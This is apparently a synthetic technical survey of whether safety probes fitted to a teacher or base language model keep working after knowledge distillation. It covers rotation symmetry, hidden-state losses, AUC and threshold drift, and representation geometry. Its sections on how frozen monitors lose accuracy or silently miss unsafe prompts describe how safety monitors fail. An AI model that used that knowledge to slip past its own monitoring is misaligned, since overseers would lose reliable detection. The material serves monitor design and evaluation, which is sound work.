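# Whether distilled student models keep the internal structure that safety detectors rely on

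## What distillation is and what safety detectors read

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get small models that behave like large ones and cost less to run. Safety detectors are classifiers that read a language model's internal state and flag something worrying, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers fit each detector to one model, so a detector built for the teacher may not work on the student.

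Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, call distillation a core component of training and deploying large language models, and cite Llama 3 and Phi-4-Mini as examples. Detectors have also moved from research into products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the misuse detectors Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. A company that monitors a large model this way and wants to ship a small distilled one has a practical reason to care whether the detector also works on the small model.

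### Four ways to distil a model

A language model takes in a text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the classic form of distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and explained why the probabilities of wrong answers are worth copying. The ratios between them contain information about how the teacher generalises. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

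Such small numbers barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. They divide every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Take three tokens with logits 6, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At temperature 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%, and the order of the two unlikely tokens now matters to the loss. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, give the loss in its modern form:

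$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \alpha\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{student}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of token positions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the student gives low probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the actual next token, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two losses. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for softening, which scales the gradients by about $1/\tau^2$.

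A student can learn a lot through this channel. Hinton and colleagues distilled a handwritten-digit recogniser using a training set with every 3 removed. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for the answer "3", a single constant, was much too low. After they raised it, the student misread only 14.

Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to them, which outsiders often lack. Another form of distillation needs only text. The teacher writes responses, and the student trains to predict each token in them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, classify this as sequence-level distillation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, made six small reasoning models this way by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models for two to three passes over 800,000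 samples curated with R1, the large reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of its probabilities, so with enough text the training target is much the same as when matching the probabilities directly.

Developers can also train on the teacher's internal states. Guigon and colleagues record the vector the teacher computes at its middle layer and penalise the squared distance between it and the student's middle-layer vector, after scaling both to the same magnitude. The vectors have different numbers of entries (2,560 in their teacher, 640 or 1,152 in their students), so a small trainable map, the regressor, first converts the student's vector into the teacher's format. This matters for detectors because the student has to match the teacher only after the conversion, which leaves its raw coordinates free. In their pre-training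 experiments, the extra signal did not consistently improve performance on downstream tasks over matching probabilities alone.

All three methods can share a weakness when the training text comes from somebody other than the student. A student that makes an early mistake ends up in a context the teacher's text never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write and having the teacher score every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a novice rarely reaches, and the on-policy kind to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves. The penalty the company uses is the reverse KL divergence, an average over text $x$ that the student $\pi_\theta$ generates:

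$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\right]$$

Training penalizes a token heavily when the student gave it a high probability and the teacher gave it a low one. In one example, the student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that begin the misleading phrases get heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer does not, because the teacher would also have predicted it from the preceding text.

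Developers choose separately whose text the student trains on and what the student has to match. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, matches hidden states on text the student wrote. Unless a developer adds a hidden-state term, the loss depends only on output probabilities, so it doesn't directly train the student's internal states to stay where a detector expects them.

### Activations, probes and thresholds

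A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to a running sum, the residual stream: $h^{k+1} = h^k + f^{k+1}(h^k)$. An activation is the vector in that stream at one layer for one token. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 4,096 coordinates.

The simplest detector is a linear probe, which scores an activation $x$ by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant, $w\cdot x + b$. To train one, a developer collects prompts labelled safe or unsafe, saves the model's activations on them at a chosen layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression so that unsafe prompts score high and safe ones low. A few hundred examples can be enough. Kramár and colleagues point out that running the probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes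 the activations anyway. Developers usually process the activations before fitting the probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the activations of a prompt's last eight tokens, then subtracts each coordinate's mean over the training prompts and divides by its standard deviation. Those means and deviations are part of the probe, so a frozen probe, one applied to a changed model with nothing refitted, keeps them along with the weights.

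An even simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones. The result is the safety direction, and projecting an activation onto it gives a score. Unlike logistic regression, this method ignores how widely the activations scatter around their averages.

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, and a model produced the invented values in the second column below. The safe prompts average (1, 1) and the unsafe ones (4, 2), so the safety direction is (3, 1) and the score of an activation $(x, y)$ is $3x + y$. The remaining columns show two ways further training might change the activations, with scores from the original formula.

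| Prompt | Original activation | Score | After a shift | Old formula's score | After a quarter turn | Old formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe A | (0, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) | 8 | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| Safe B | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 1) | 10 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Safe C | (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 3) | 15 | (−2, 2) | −4 |
| Unsafe A | (3, 2) | 11 | (5, 3) | 18 | (−2, 3) | −3 |
| Unsafe B | (4, 1) | 13 | (6, 2) | 20 | (−1, 4) | 1 |
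| Unsafe C | (5, 3) | 18 | (7, 4) | 25 | (−3, 5) | −4 |

Turning a score into a flag requires a threshold. On the original model, a threshold of 9, halfway between the two average scores of 4 and 14, flags every unsafe prompt and no safe one. The false-positive rate (the share of safe prompts flagged) and the false-negative rate (the share of unsafe prompts missed) are therefore both zero. For a logistic-regression probe, the default threshold is a score of zero, where the estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half. A production team would instead set the threshold on held-out data by weighing false positives against false negatives.

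Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on this choice. One such measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the original model, the unsafe prompt scores higher in all nine pairs, so the AUC is 1. If Safe C had scored 12, it would have scored higher than Unsafe A, and the AUC would have been 8/9, or about 0.89.

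A linear score is also unaffected by some changes in activations, which helps when models change. For example, moving an activation by any multiple of (−1, 3) leaves $3x + y$ unchanged. In 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions like this, so a model's activations can move a long way without changing a given probe's score.

### Two transfer questions

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is one of the six students from the DeepSeek project. Its teacher is R1, and its starting model, the network it was before distillation, is Llama-3.1-8B. Asking whether a detector still works after distillation can therefore mean asking whether a detector from R1 works on the student, or whether one from Llama-3.1-8B does.

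A probe on R1 cannot be used directly on the student. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose activations have 7,168 coordinates according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The probe therefore has 7,168 weights, but the student's activations have only 4,096 coordinates, so the weighted sum is undefined without a map between the two spaces. Equal width would not be enough either. Yang and colleagues report that corresponding hidden states in different architectures of the same width have a cosine similarity of practically zero, so the coordinates of one model can't be read as those of the other.

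An auditor with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B is better placed. The student has the same architecture and tokeniser, so the old probe runs on it unchanged, and the only uncertainty is how well it works. Most of the direct evidence so far concerns this case. If the probe still works on the distilled version, that shows that part of Llama's own structure survived training on 800,000 samples of R1's reasoning, but not that the student acquired any of R1's structure.

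Not every distillation raises both questions. Guigon and colleagues start their students from random weights, so the only existing detector is the teacher's. When the teacher and student share an architecture and start from related weights, they may be similar enough that a probe trained on the teacher or the original student is worth trying on the distilled student. The starting model also determines what kind of detector could be lost. Five of the six DeepSeek students began as models without chat training, whereas the 70-billion-parameter one began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

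### Four meanings of "kept"

Even when the old probe runs on the student, researchers mean at least four different things when they report that distillation "kept" a property, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest is readability, which means that some probe, possibly a new one, can still recover the property from the student's activations. The quarter turn in the table does not affect readability. Recomputing the difference of means gives the direction (−1, 3), and scores along it are still 1, 3 and 8 for the safe prompts and 11, 13 and 18 for the unsafe ones. For the real Llama student, Tsatsos trained a new probe and got an AUC of 0.930 on XSTest, a set of prompts that puts alarming words into harmless requests ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The original probe on Llama-3.1-8B got a slightly lower 0.908. Readability is limited evidence on its own, since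 a new probe may learn from surface cues. A classifier that saw only the characters of the prompt reached 0.728 on the same test.

A stronger claim is that the old probe still ranks examples correctly, which is what an unchanged AUC means. If it does, the information must still be readable, since the old probe can read it. The quarter turn shows that information can also stay readable when the old probe fails. The original formula now gives safe and unsafe prompts the same three scores, and its AUC drops from 1 to exactly 0.5. Distillation did not affect Llama as drastically, and the frozen probe scored 0.897 on the distilled student.

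A detector can still rank prompts correctly when its threshold no longer works. After the shift in the table, every score is 7 points higher and the AUC is still 1, but the old threshold of 9 now flags two of the three safe prompts. Hinton and colleagues' digit student had a similar fault at its output, where it could tell a 3 from other digits but had the cut-off in the wrong place. Tsatsos found a milder version with benign prompts that sound harmful. Probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts across four starting models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled versions. Yet no AUC fell by more than 0.015 on the test that included those prompts. Tsatsos had not tuned the threshold on any data, so the results show that scores drift but are weaker evidence about what would happen to a carefully calibrated monitor.

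Finally, a direction may or may not still control behaviour. A student could carry a trace of harmfulness that a probe can read but that its later layers have stopped using. Probe scores can't rule this out, because a probe only observes. To test for control, researchers add a multiple of the direction (a steering vector) to the activations while the model runs, or remove the component along it, and check whether the model refuses more or less than before. Tsatsos did not run this test, so the good AUCs don't show whether the direction still controls the student's behaviour. A monitor that only raises flags can work without causal control, but a developer who wants to change the student's behaviour through the old direction needs it.

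## What theory says about which structure a student must keep

Very different activations can produce the same outputs. A student trained only on outputs could therefore, in principle, copy its teacher's behaviour perfectly without any of the activations that the teacher's detectors rely on.

### Rotating a layer without changing the output

Take a network with one hidden layer. It multiplies an input $x$, written as a row of numbers, by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get the activation $h = xW_1$, and multiplies that by $W_2$ to get the output. Now pick any rotation matrix $Q$. Its transpose $Q^\top$ is the reverse rotation, so $QQ^\top = I$. If a developer replaces $W_1$ with $W_1Q$ and $W_2$ with $Q^\top W_2$, the output is

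$$(xW_1Q)(Q^\top W_2) = xW_1W_2,$$

exactly as before, although the hidden activation is now $hQ$ instead of $h$.

A probe with weights $w$ gave the score $h\cdot w$ on the old network. On the new network it gives $hQw$, the score that a probe with weights $Qw$ would have given on the old one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation typically leaves $Qw$ at about 89° to $w$, so practically every old probe on that layer now measures an unrelated direction. All the information is still there, and a probe with weights $Q^\top w$ gives the old scores exactly. The quarter turn in the earlier table is a two-dimensional example of such a rotation.

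Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the hidden layer of a small network trained to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. Adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate kept the change in outputs to about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. Without that adjustment, the outputs changed by as much as 25.5.

Transformers restrict this freedom somewhat because all layers read from and add to the same residual stream. A developer who rotates the stream has to rotate every matrix that writes to it and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. Most models also normalise the stream before each read. They scale the activation to a standard size, which commutes with rotation, and then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does not commute with rotation if the gains are unequal. Han concludes that the symmetry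 is exact only for reorderings of coordinates, sign flips and rotations among coordinates with equal gains, and approximate otherwise. But because a gain is a multiplication, a developer can fold the gains into the next weight matrix, set them all to one, and then rotate freely.

### Where a student's coordinates come from

The existence of such rotated twins doesn't mean that distillation produces them. *CrossGMN* (2026), a paper on networks that transform the weights of other networks, includes a relevant proof. An output-matching loss depends on the teacher only through its outputs, so replacing the teacher with a rotated twin would leave every training step unchanged and produce the same student. Reordering the student's neurons before training, however, reorders each gradient in the same way, so the trained student is the original one with its neurons reordered. (The proof assumes that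 the optimiser applies the same rule to all weights and that the training batches are the same.) The student's coordinates therefore come from its starting weights, and the teacher's coordinates don't influence them.

Theory also gives a reason to expect that training won't rotate the coordinates needlessly. Rotating the stream and undoing the rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is flat along such rotations and plain gradient descent doesn't push the weights along them. This holds only roughly for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient. Training can still rotate particular directions, such as the safety direction, as it changes what the model does.

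A frozen probe trained on the student's starting model has a reasonable chance of working on the student, but one trained on the teacher usually won't work. Students built from the teacher's own layers are an exception, because their starting weights come from the teacher. Han made students by re-initialising some of a teacher's layers, and notes that the remaining layers keep teacher and student in a largely shared coordinate frame.

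### What equal outputs do fix

At the last layer, the outputs constrain the activations much more tightly. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models of the same width $d$. Write $\gamma(x)$ for a model's final hidden state and $\Lambda$ for its output matrix, which has one row per token, so that the logits are $\Lambda\gamma(x)$. Suppose that models A and B give identical logits on a set of inputs, that the final hidden states on those inputs span all $d$ dimensions, and that both output matrices have rank $d$. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix $M$ with

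$$\gamma_B(x) = M\gamma_A(x) \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in the set.}$$

The proof uses $d$ tokens whose rows in $\Lambda_B$ are linearly independent. Their logits give $d$ linear equations for $\gamma_B(x)$, whose solution is a fixed matrix times $\gamma_A(x)$. If the output layers have biases, the relation can also include a constant shift, $\gamma_B(x) = M\gamma_A(x) + b$.

A linear probe can therefore be adapted to B. If $w$ works on A, then $M^{-\top}w$ gives the same scores on B. A frozen probe may not work on B, because $M$ can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Lee and Kondor also found that the simple families of probes that can always be rewritten for the new coordinates are polynomials up to some fixed degree, of which linear probes are the simplest useful case. Probes that rely on a few chosen coordinates can't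 always be rewritten this way. In a synthetic test with 64 dimensions, a full quadratic probe rewritten for new coordinates reproduced its original scores to within about $10^{-11}$, but one restricted to the same 50 terms as before did far worse than guessing the average.

No real student matches its teacher exactly, so the approximate version matters more. If the mean squared difference in logits is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then a linear map predicts $\gamma_B$ from $\gamma_A$ with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. The smallest singular value of B's output matrix, $\sigma$, measures how strongly the logits respond to the direction that affects them least. The guarantee is weak when $\sigma$ is small, because a student can badly misrepresent a direction that has little effect on the next token while barely increasing its loss.

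The theorem applies to the teacher and student, whose outputs distillation makes alike, but not to the starting model and the student, whose outputs distillation deliberately makes different. It also assumes equal widths, and logits computed from 7,168 coordinates can vary in more dimensions than a student with 4,096 can reproduce. Most importantly, it holds at the last layer, and Lee and Kondor leave open whether a similar result holds in the middle layers, where detectors usually read. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Tsatsos selected layers between 12 and 23. Several nonlinear layers then lie between the probe and the output, so two models could reach the same output through quite different intermediate steps.

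Their experiments suggest that linear maps between models often work anyway. A bank of eleven probes reads at most eleven directions out of thousands, so a map only has to preserve those. They fitted maps on unlabelled texts run through both models, then used them to transfer the probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Mistral-7B, which is from a different company. The toxicity probe had an AUC of 0.976 on Qwen and 0.926 on Mistral. The jailbreak probe's AUC dropped from 0.974 to 0.669, which would make it a poor monitor. With a randomly initialised target model, the AUCs were 0.580 for toxicity and 0.522 for jailbreaks. Neither model was distilled from the other, so these results show what two separately trained models share and don't measure any effect of distillation.

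### Losses on hidden states

Developers who want the student to keep more of the teacher's structure can train on hidden states directly. But Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) show in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment* that the usual losses can be very low or even zero when the student's geometry is quite different from the teacher's. They use "geometry" to mean the inner products between activations. If the rows of a matrix $R$ are the activations for $n$ examples, each scaled to length one, the Gram matrix $K = RR^\top$ contains the cosine between every pair. The geometries agree when the student's Gram matrix $K_s$ equals the teacher's $K_t$.

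The most common loss applies a trainable map, here a matrix $P$, to the student's activations $R_s$ and measures the squared error against the teacher's activations $R_t$, $\|R_sP - R_t\|^2$. This loss can be zero even when the two geometries differ. If two of the student's activations are 10° apart and the teacher's are 90° apart, the loss on this pair can still be zero, because a linear map can send any two independent vectors to any other two. Bhattarai and colleagues prove that zero loss guarantees equal geometry only if $P$ preserves lengths and angles, at least in the directions the student's activations occupy.

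A linear detector can still work if $R_sP = R_t$ exactly, because the teacher's probe then gives its old scores on the student's projected activations. A developer who keeps $P$ after training therefore has a working detector for the student on the examples where the equality holds. In practice, the loss never reaches zero, and most of the squared error comes from the directions in which activations vary most. A student can therefore have a low loss and still reproduce a low-variance safety direction badly.

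Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the projection. It subtracts the mean activation from each model's activations, computes the two Gram matrices, and takes the cosine similarity between them as if each were one long vector:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \hat K_t, \hat K_s\rangle}{\|\hat K_t\|\,\|\hat K_s\|}$$

A CKA of 1 means zero loss. To see what this allows, start with two models whose geometries agree. In one of them, shrink every activation by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$ and give all of them the same new coordinate, $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. They still have length one. With $\epsilon = 0.75$, two activations that pointed in opposite directions are now only 60° apart. But subtracting the mean removes the new coordinate, and dividing by the norms removes the shrinkage, so the CKA loss is exactly zero. (Bhattarai and colleagues use this construction with an uncentred formula, for which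 they prove that the loss is at most $\epsilon$.)

They recommend two other losses. One is the size of the difference between the Gram matrices, $\|K_t - K_s\|$. The other is the Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|R_sQ - R_t\|$$

A generalised formula covers models of different widths. Either loss is zero exactly when the two Gram matrices are equal. Both still ignore rotation by design, so every frozen probe could fail on a student with zero loss. But a rotation would then be enough to repair the probes, and the Procrustes calculation finds that rotation. When Han rotated the half-moon network's activations, this calculation recovered the rotation almost exactly.

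The measured benefits are modest. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a small BERT student scored 54.97 with the Procrustes loss and 52.04 with CKA, each combined with the usual losses. For a 1.3-billion-parameter student following instructions, the scores were 11.11 and 11.00, respectively, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. These scores measure task performance, not whether detectors carry over any better.

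Hidden-state losses fail badly on their own. Han re-initialised all the decoder layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained them. Matching CKA alone brought it to 0.999, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about three million times the teacher's. Matching the output probabilities alone brought perplexity to within 2% of the teacher's, with CKA at only 0.894. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the CKA loss used just the last token of each text and the output loss used every token. An output loss restricted to the last token also left perplexity more than 700 times the teacher's. A further experiment, which distilled Qwen2.5-1.5B into an undamaged 0.5B model, doesn't have this problem. Matching projected hidden states alone raised perplexity from 21 to over a million, while matching outputs alone lowered it slightly. The CKA of 0.894 is the more useful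 result for detectors, because it shows that a student can predict text about as well as its teacher while its internal geometry is measurably different.

What the student learns also depends on the training text. Han re-initialised 40% of the middle layers and trained with the CKA loss on text from one domain. CKA reached 0.998 on that domain but only 0.53 on another. Adding text from the second domain to the training data raised the second figure to 0.996. This raises a concern for safety detectors when the distillation text contains few harmful requests. The concern is smaller for a student like DeepSeek's, which starts with its representations intact, than for one that has to rebuild them from random weights.

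### Information that never reaches the outputs

A teacher's hidden states can also contain information that its outputs don't convey. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained a small two-layer probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer five-option algebra problems. The probe got 50.3% right and a linear probe got 50.6%, compared with 44.7% for the model's own answers. On easy science questions, where the model already got 96.6% right, the two-layer probe added only 0.6 percentage points.

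Their method, PROBE-KD, then trains the student on the probe's answer probabilities instead of the teacher's. On the algebra problems, an 86-million-parameter student got 29.4% this way and 26.6% with ordinary output distillation. But the probe had learned from the correct answers, and a student trained on those answers without a teacher got 29.3%. Brown and Russell also trained a probe without answer labels, which allows a better comparison, and its student got 28.5%. That suggests some of the extra information was in the teacher's states, though the gain over ordinary distillation is under two points on a task where guessing gets 20%.

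The probe's advantage over the teacher is the stronger evidence. It matters for safety because people often want detectors for properties that a model's outputs don't reveal, such as whether the model believes its own answer. If a property has no effect on the teacher's outputs, output distillation doesn't train the student to represent it. If the student represents it anyway, the representation came from the student's earlier training.

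### How much a rotation costs a frozen probe

For a student that shares its starting model's coordinates, a simple Gaussian model gives a baseline for how far the relevant direction can turn before the old probe stops working. Suppose the activations of safe and unsafe prompts form two Gaussian clouds, both with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, whose centres are a distance $D$ apart. A probe along the line between the centres separates the average scores by $d' = D/\sigma$ standard deviations.

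In units of $\sigma$, a random unsafe score minus a random safe one is Gaussian with mean $d'$ and variance 2, since each score contributes a variance of 1. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}).$$

Now let the clouds turn by an angle $\theta$ while the probe stays where it was. Only the part of the separation that lies along the probe counts, which is $D\cos\theta$. The spread of the scores is the same as before because the clouds are round. The probe therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of its separation:

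$$\mathrm{AUC}_\theta = \Phi\!\left(\cos\theta\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})\right)$$

An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to $d' \approx 1.81$. A 30° rotation reduces $d'$ to 1.57 and the AUC to about 0.867, a 35° rotation reduces them to 1.48 and 0.853, and a 60° rotation leaves an AUC of 0.74. Rotations that sound large therefore reduce the AUC fairly little in this model, but a random rotation, which would be close to 90°, would leave an AUC of about 0.51.

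Real activations are anisotropic, meaning that they spread much further in some directions than in others, and this can change the answer completely. Suppose the activations turn so that the frozen probe picks up some of a neighbouring direction in which the spread is $r$ times as large. That direction adds noise to the score and no separation. The share of $d'$ that survives is

$$\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{\cos^2\theta + r^2\sin^2\theta}}.$$

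When the neighbouring direction has ten times the spread ($r = 10$), a 5° turn leaves about 75% of the separation and lowers an AUC of 0.90 to 0.83. With equal spread in every direction, the same loss would take a turn of about 41°. When the neighbouring direction has a tenth of the spread, a 30° turn leaves 99.8% of the separation. The angle alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a probe still works. In Tsatsos's distilled students, the safety direction had turned by up to 35°. Frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the cosine rule predicted 82% to 86%.

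### When all the scores shift

A frozen probe can also fail even if it separates the two classes as well as before. In the earlier table, the shift left the AUC unchanged, but the old threshold flagged safe prompts. This can happen even when the student's outputs match the teacher's, because the constant $b$ in Lee and Kondor's relation shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount.

For the same detector, with an AUC of 0.90 and Gaussian scores, a threshold that flags 1% of safe prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above the average safe score. The table shows the effect of shifting all scores by an equal amount, measured in standard deviations.

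| Shift in every score | AUC | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.0% | 30% |
| +0.5 | 0.90 | 3.4% | 49% |
| +1 | 0.90 | 9.2% | 69% |

An upward shift is hard to miss because it raises false alarms. A shift of one standard deviation increases them from 10,000 to about 92,000 per million safe requests. A downward shift is more dangerous. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the detector catches about half as many unsafe prompts, but false alarms also fall by about three quarters, so a team that tracked only false alarms would think the detector had improved.

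## Measurements of spread, dimension and anisotropy in students

A small rotation harms a frozen probe much more when activations vary widely along a neighbouring direction, so it matters whether distillation changes their spread. Activations became narrower in some students and broader in others, depending on the training loss, the student's size and the model chosen for comparison. These measurements don't support the common claim that distillation generally squeezes a student's activations into fewer directions.

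### What each measure captures

The oldest measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between the activations $x_i$ of $n$ randomly chosen inputs:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

Anisotropy is close to 0 when activations point evenly in all directions and 1 when they all point the same way. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports about 0.6 for layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 for the last layer.

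A high mean cosine often reflects a shared offset rather than a narrow spread. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 8 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the common vector and to each other. The mean cosine is then 64/65, or about 0.985, even though the individual parts use as many directions as there are inputs. The mean cosine can also be low when the activations use only one dimension. If they all lie on one line through the origin, half of them pointing each way, it is about 0, and *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) warns of such cases. The result also depends on which of the model's vectors are compared. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999 in the final internal state of a Mamba language model, but 0.453 in the same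 model's averaged token outputs.

Two other measures avoid the offset problem by subtracting the mean activation first. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ be the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation in turn. The share of component $i$ is $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$. The top component's share, $p_1$, is a measure in itself, and the effective rank summarises all the shares:

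$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, whereas shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Some studies, such as *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025), do not subtract the mean, so a large mean counts as the top component.

Effective rank counts straight directions. Intrinsic dimension allows for curvature, so points evenly spaced around a circle have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. The Two-NN method, which *Twins* (2026) sets out step by step, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points are locally uniform in $d$ dimensions, the share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$ is

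$$F(\mu) = 1-\mu^{-d}.$$

Half the points have a ratio above 2 in one dimension, but only about one in a thousand does in ten dimensions. Plotting $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln\mu$ gives a line through the origin with slope $d$. For SigLIP, an image encoder whose features have 768 coordinates, the estimated dimension is about 15.

Parallelogram loss measures structure instead of spread. If a model represents "woman" relative to "man" in the same way as "queen" relative to "king", the four activations form a parallelogram. For activations $E_a$ to $E_d$ of the four words, the loss is

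$$\frac{\|E_a-E_b-E_c+E_d\|}{\sqrt{\|E_a\|^2+\|E_b\|^2+\|E_c\|^2+\|E_d\|^2}}.$$

The loss is 0 for a perfect parallelogram and 1 for four perpendicular vectors. This measure matters for detectors because a single safety direction is useful only if harmful and harmless prompts differ in roughly the same way across many topics.

### Language models before and after distillation

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek's Qwen students with base models of the same size. They recorded activations halfway through each network for pairs of related words, reduced them to 20 principal components and computed the parallelogram loss. The base model generally had the lower loss at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 14 billion the student had the lower loss on every type of relation. Baek and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger students develop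 more structured representations.

The two students differed in the type of base model as well as in size. DeepSeek made the 1.5-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, and the 14-billion-parameter one from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B. The base models also had no further training on long reasoning texts, so comparing the students with them can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of learning from R1 in particular.

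A Turkish text encoder showed a much larger change. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) trained the 149-million-parameter model from scratch, then distilled Qwen3-Embedding-8B into it so that its embedding of each text pointed in the same direction as the teacher's.

| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.984 | 0.085 |
| Effective rank | 117.9 | 157.2 |
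| Top component's share of variance | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Retrieval score (NDCG@10) | 0.236 | 0.593 |

This is the opposite of narrowing, but distillation may not be the cause. The loss included a regulariser, with a weight of 0.05, that pushes the embeddings of different texts towards right angles to each other. Yılmaz and colleagues applied the regulariser to the same 768-coordinate output on which they measured anisotropy, and they report no run without it.

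The mean cosine also exaggerates the change in spread. In the simple offset model above, a fall from 0.984 to 0.085 means the common vector shrank from about eight times the length of the individual parts to about 0.3 times their length, while the effective rank rose by only a third. A frozen probe still subtracts the old mean, so losing such an offset would shift all its scores equally and could make its threshold useless.

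Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison for chat models in *Janus-MOPD*. They followed two four-billion-parameter students through on-policy distillation from five teachers. The teachers were copies of the student's starting model, each trained by reinforcement learning in one domain: mathematics, code, science, tool use or scientific safety. At 42 points in training, Yu and colleagues recorded the last token's representation on 10,000 fixed prompts per domain. Effective rank rose at first, then fell, but finished above its starting value. When they instead trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning on all five domains, effective rank finished below its starting value. Distillation therefore left this student's representations broader than those of both its starting model and the model trained without teachers.

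They also measured whether the main directions had moved, which effective rank can't show. With $u_a$ and $v_b$ as the top 16 principal components at two points in training, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{Sim}_{16}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{a=1}^{16}\sum_{b=1}^{16}(u_a\cdot v_b)^2.$$

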